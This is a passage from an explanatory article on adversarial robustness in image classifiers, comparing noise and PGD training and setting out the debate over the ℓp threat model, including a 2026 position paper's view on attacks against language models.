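The ordinary network scores 97.6% under noise and 0% under AutoAttack, close to the invented example. PGD training scores higher than noise training, even under noise. AT-PR, an adversarial method designed for probabilistic robustness, does slightly better than PGD training under noise but takes five times as long per epoch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

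That conclusion depends partly on which images they count. They leave out images that a network gets wrong without noise, because a wrong answer that never changes is not robust. But that is equally a reason to count those images as failures, which can be done by multiplying each noise score by the clean accuracy. The ordinary network then scores 92.6% at a noise level of 0.03, against 83.5% for PGD training. At 0.12, PGD training is well ahead, by 79.5% to 44.6%. Adversarial training is therefore a good defence against strong noise, but under weak noise its lower clean accuracy outweighs the robustness it adds.

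### The dispute over the ℓp threat model

ℓp is the general name for norms such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, the 2018 paper that pointed out how easily anyone can knock over a stop sign, argues that few real attackers have to keep their changes within such a small limit. The phishing pages that got past a commercial detector with decades-old tricks fit this argument.

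Defenders of the ℓp threat model reply that it is a measurable first step. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues on attacks against machine learning, agrees with Croce and colleagues that robustness within an ℓp limit is necessary but not sufficient. It also credits the limit with making methods comparable.

Whether ℓp robustness is necessary depends on the goal. It is necessary if a classifier must handle every picture as a person would, because that includes pictures with tiny changes. A carmaker could reasonably work on stickers and missing signs first, because its cameras may never face an attacker who controls individual pixels. The finding that larger ℓ∞ training budgets can reduce robustness to other attacks is also a problem for those who defend ℓp robustness as a first step, because progress on that step may make later ones harder.

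Rando and colleagues argue that after a decade of research on images, the problem remains largely unsolved and many tests of defences still lack rigour, even though the problem had a clear goal, a simple limit on the attacker and an easy measure of success. They expect even less progress on language models, where attackers can write anything and people disagree about which outputs are harmful.

They also include the opposing view, that researchers are finally working on real security instead of toy problems. On this view, everyone knew that ℓp limits were a simplification, but the limits were useful because the problem was still hard enough to drive progress. Researchers could set similar artificial limits for language models but have mostly chosen to study unrestricted attackers, so the problems may look harder only because researchers stopped simplifying them.

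Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on loosely defined problems are worth publishing when they reveal a clear and immediate danger. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrow, formal problems like the ℓp problem, because researchers who cannot make progress on those have little hope of solving broader ones.
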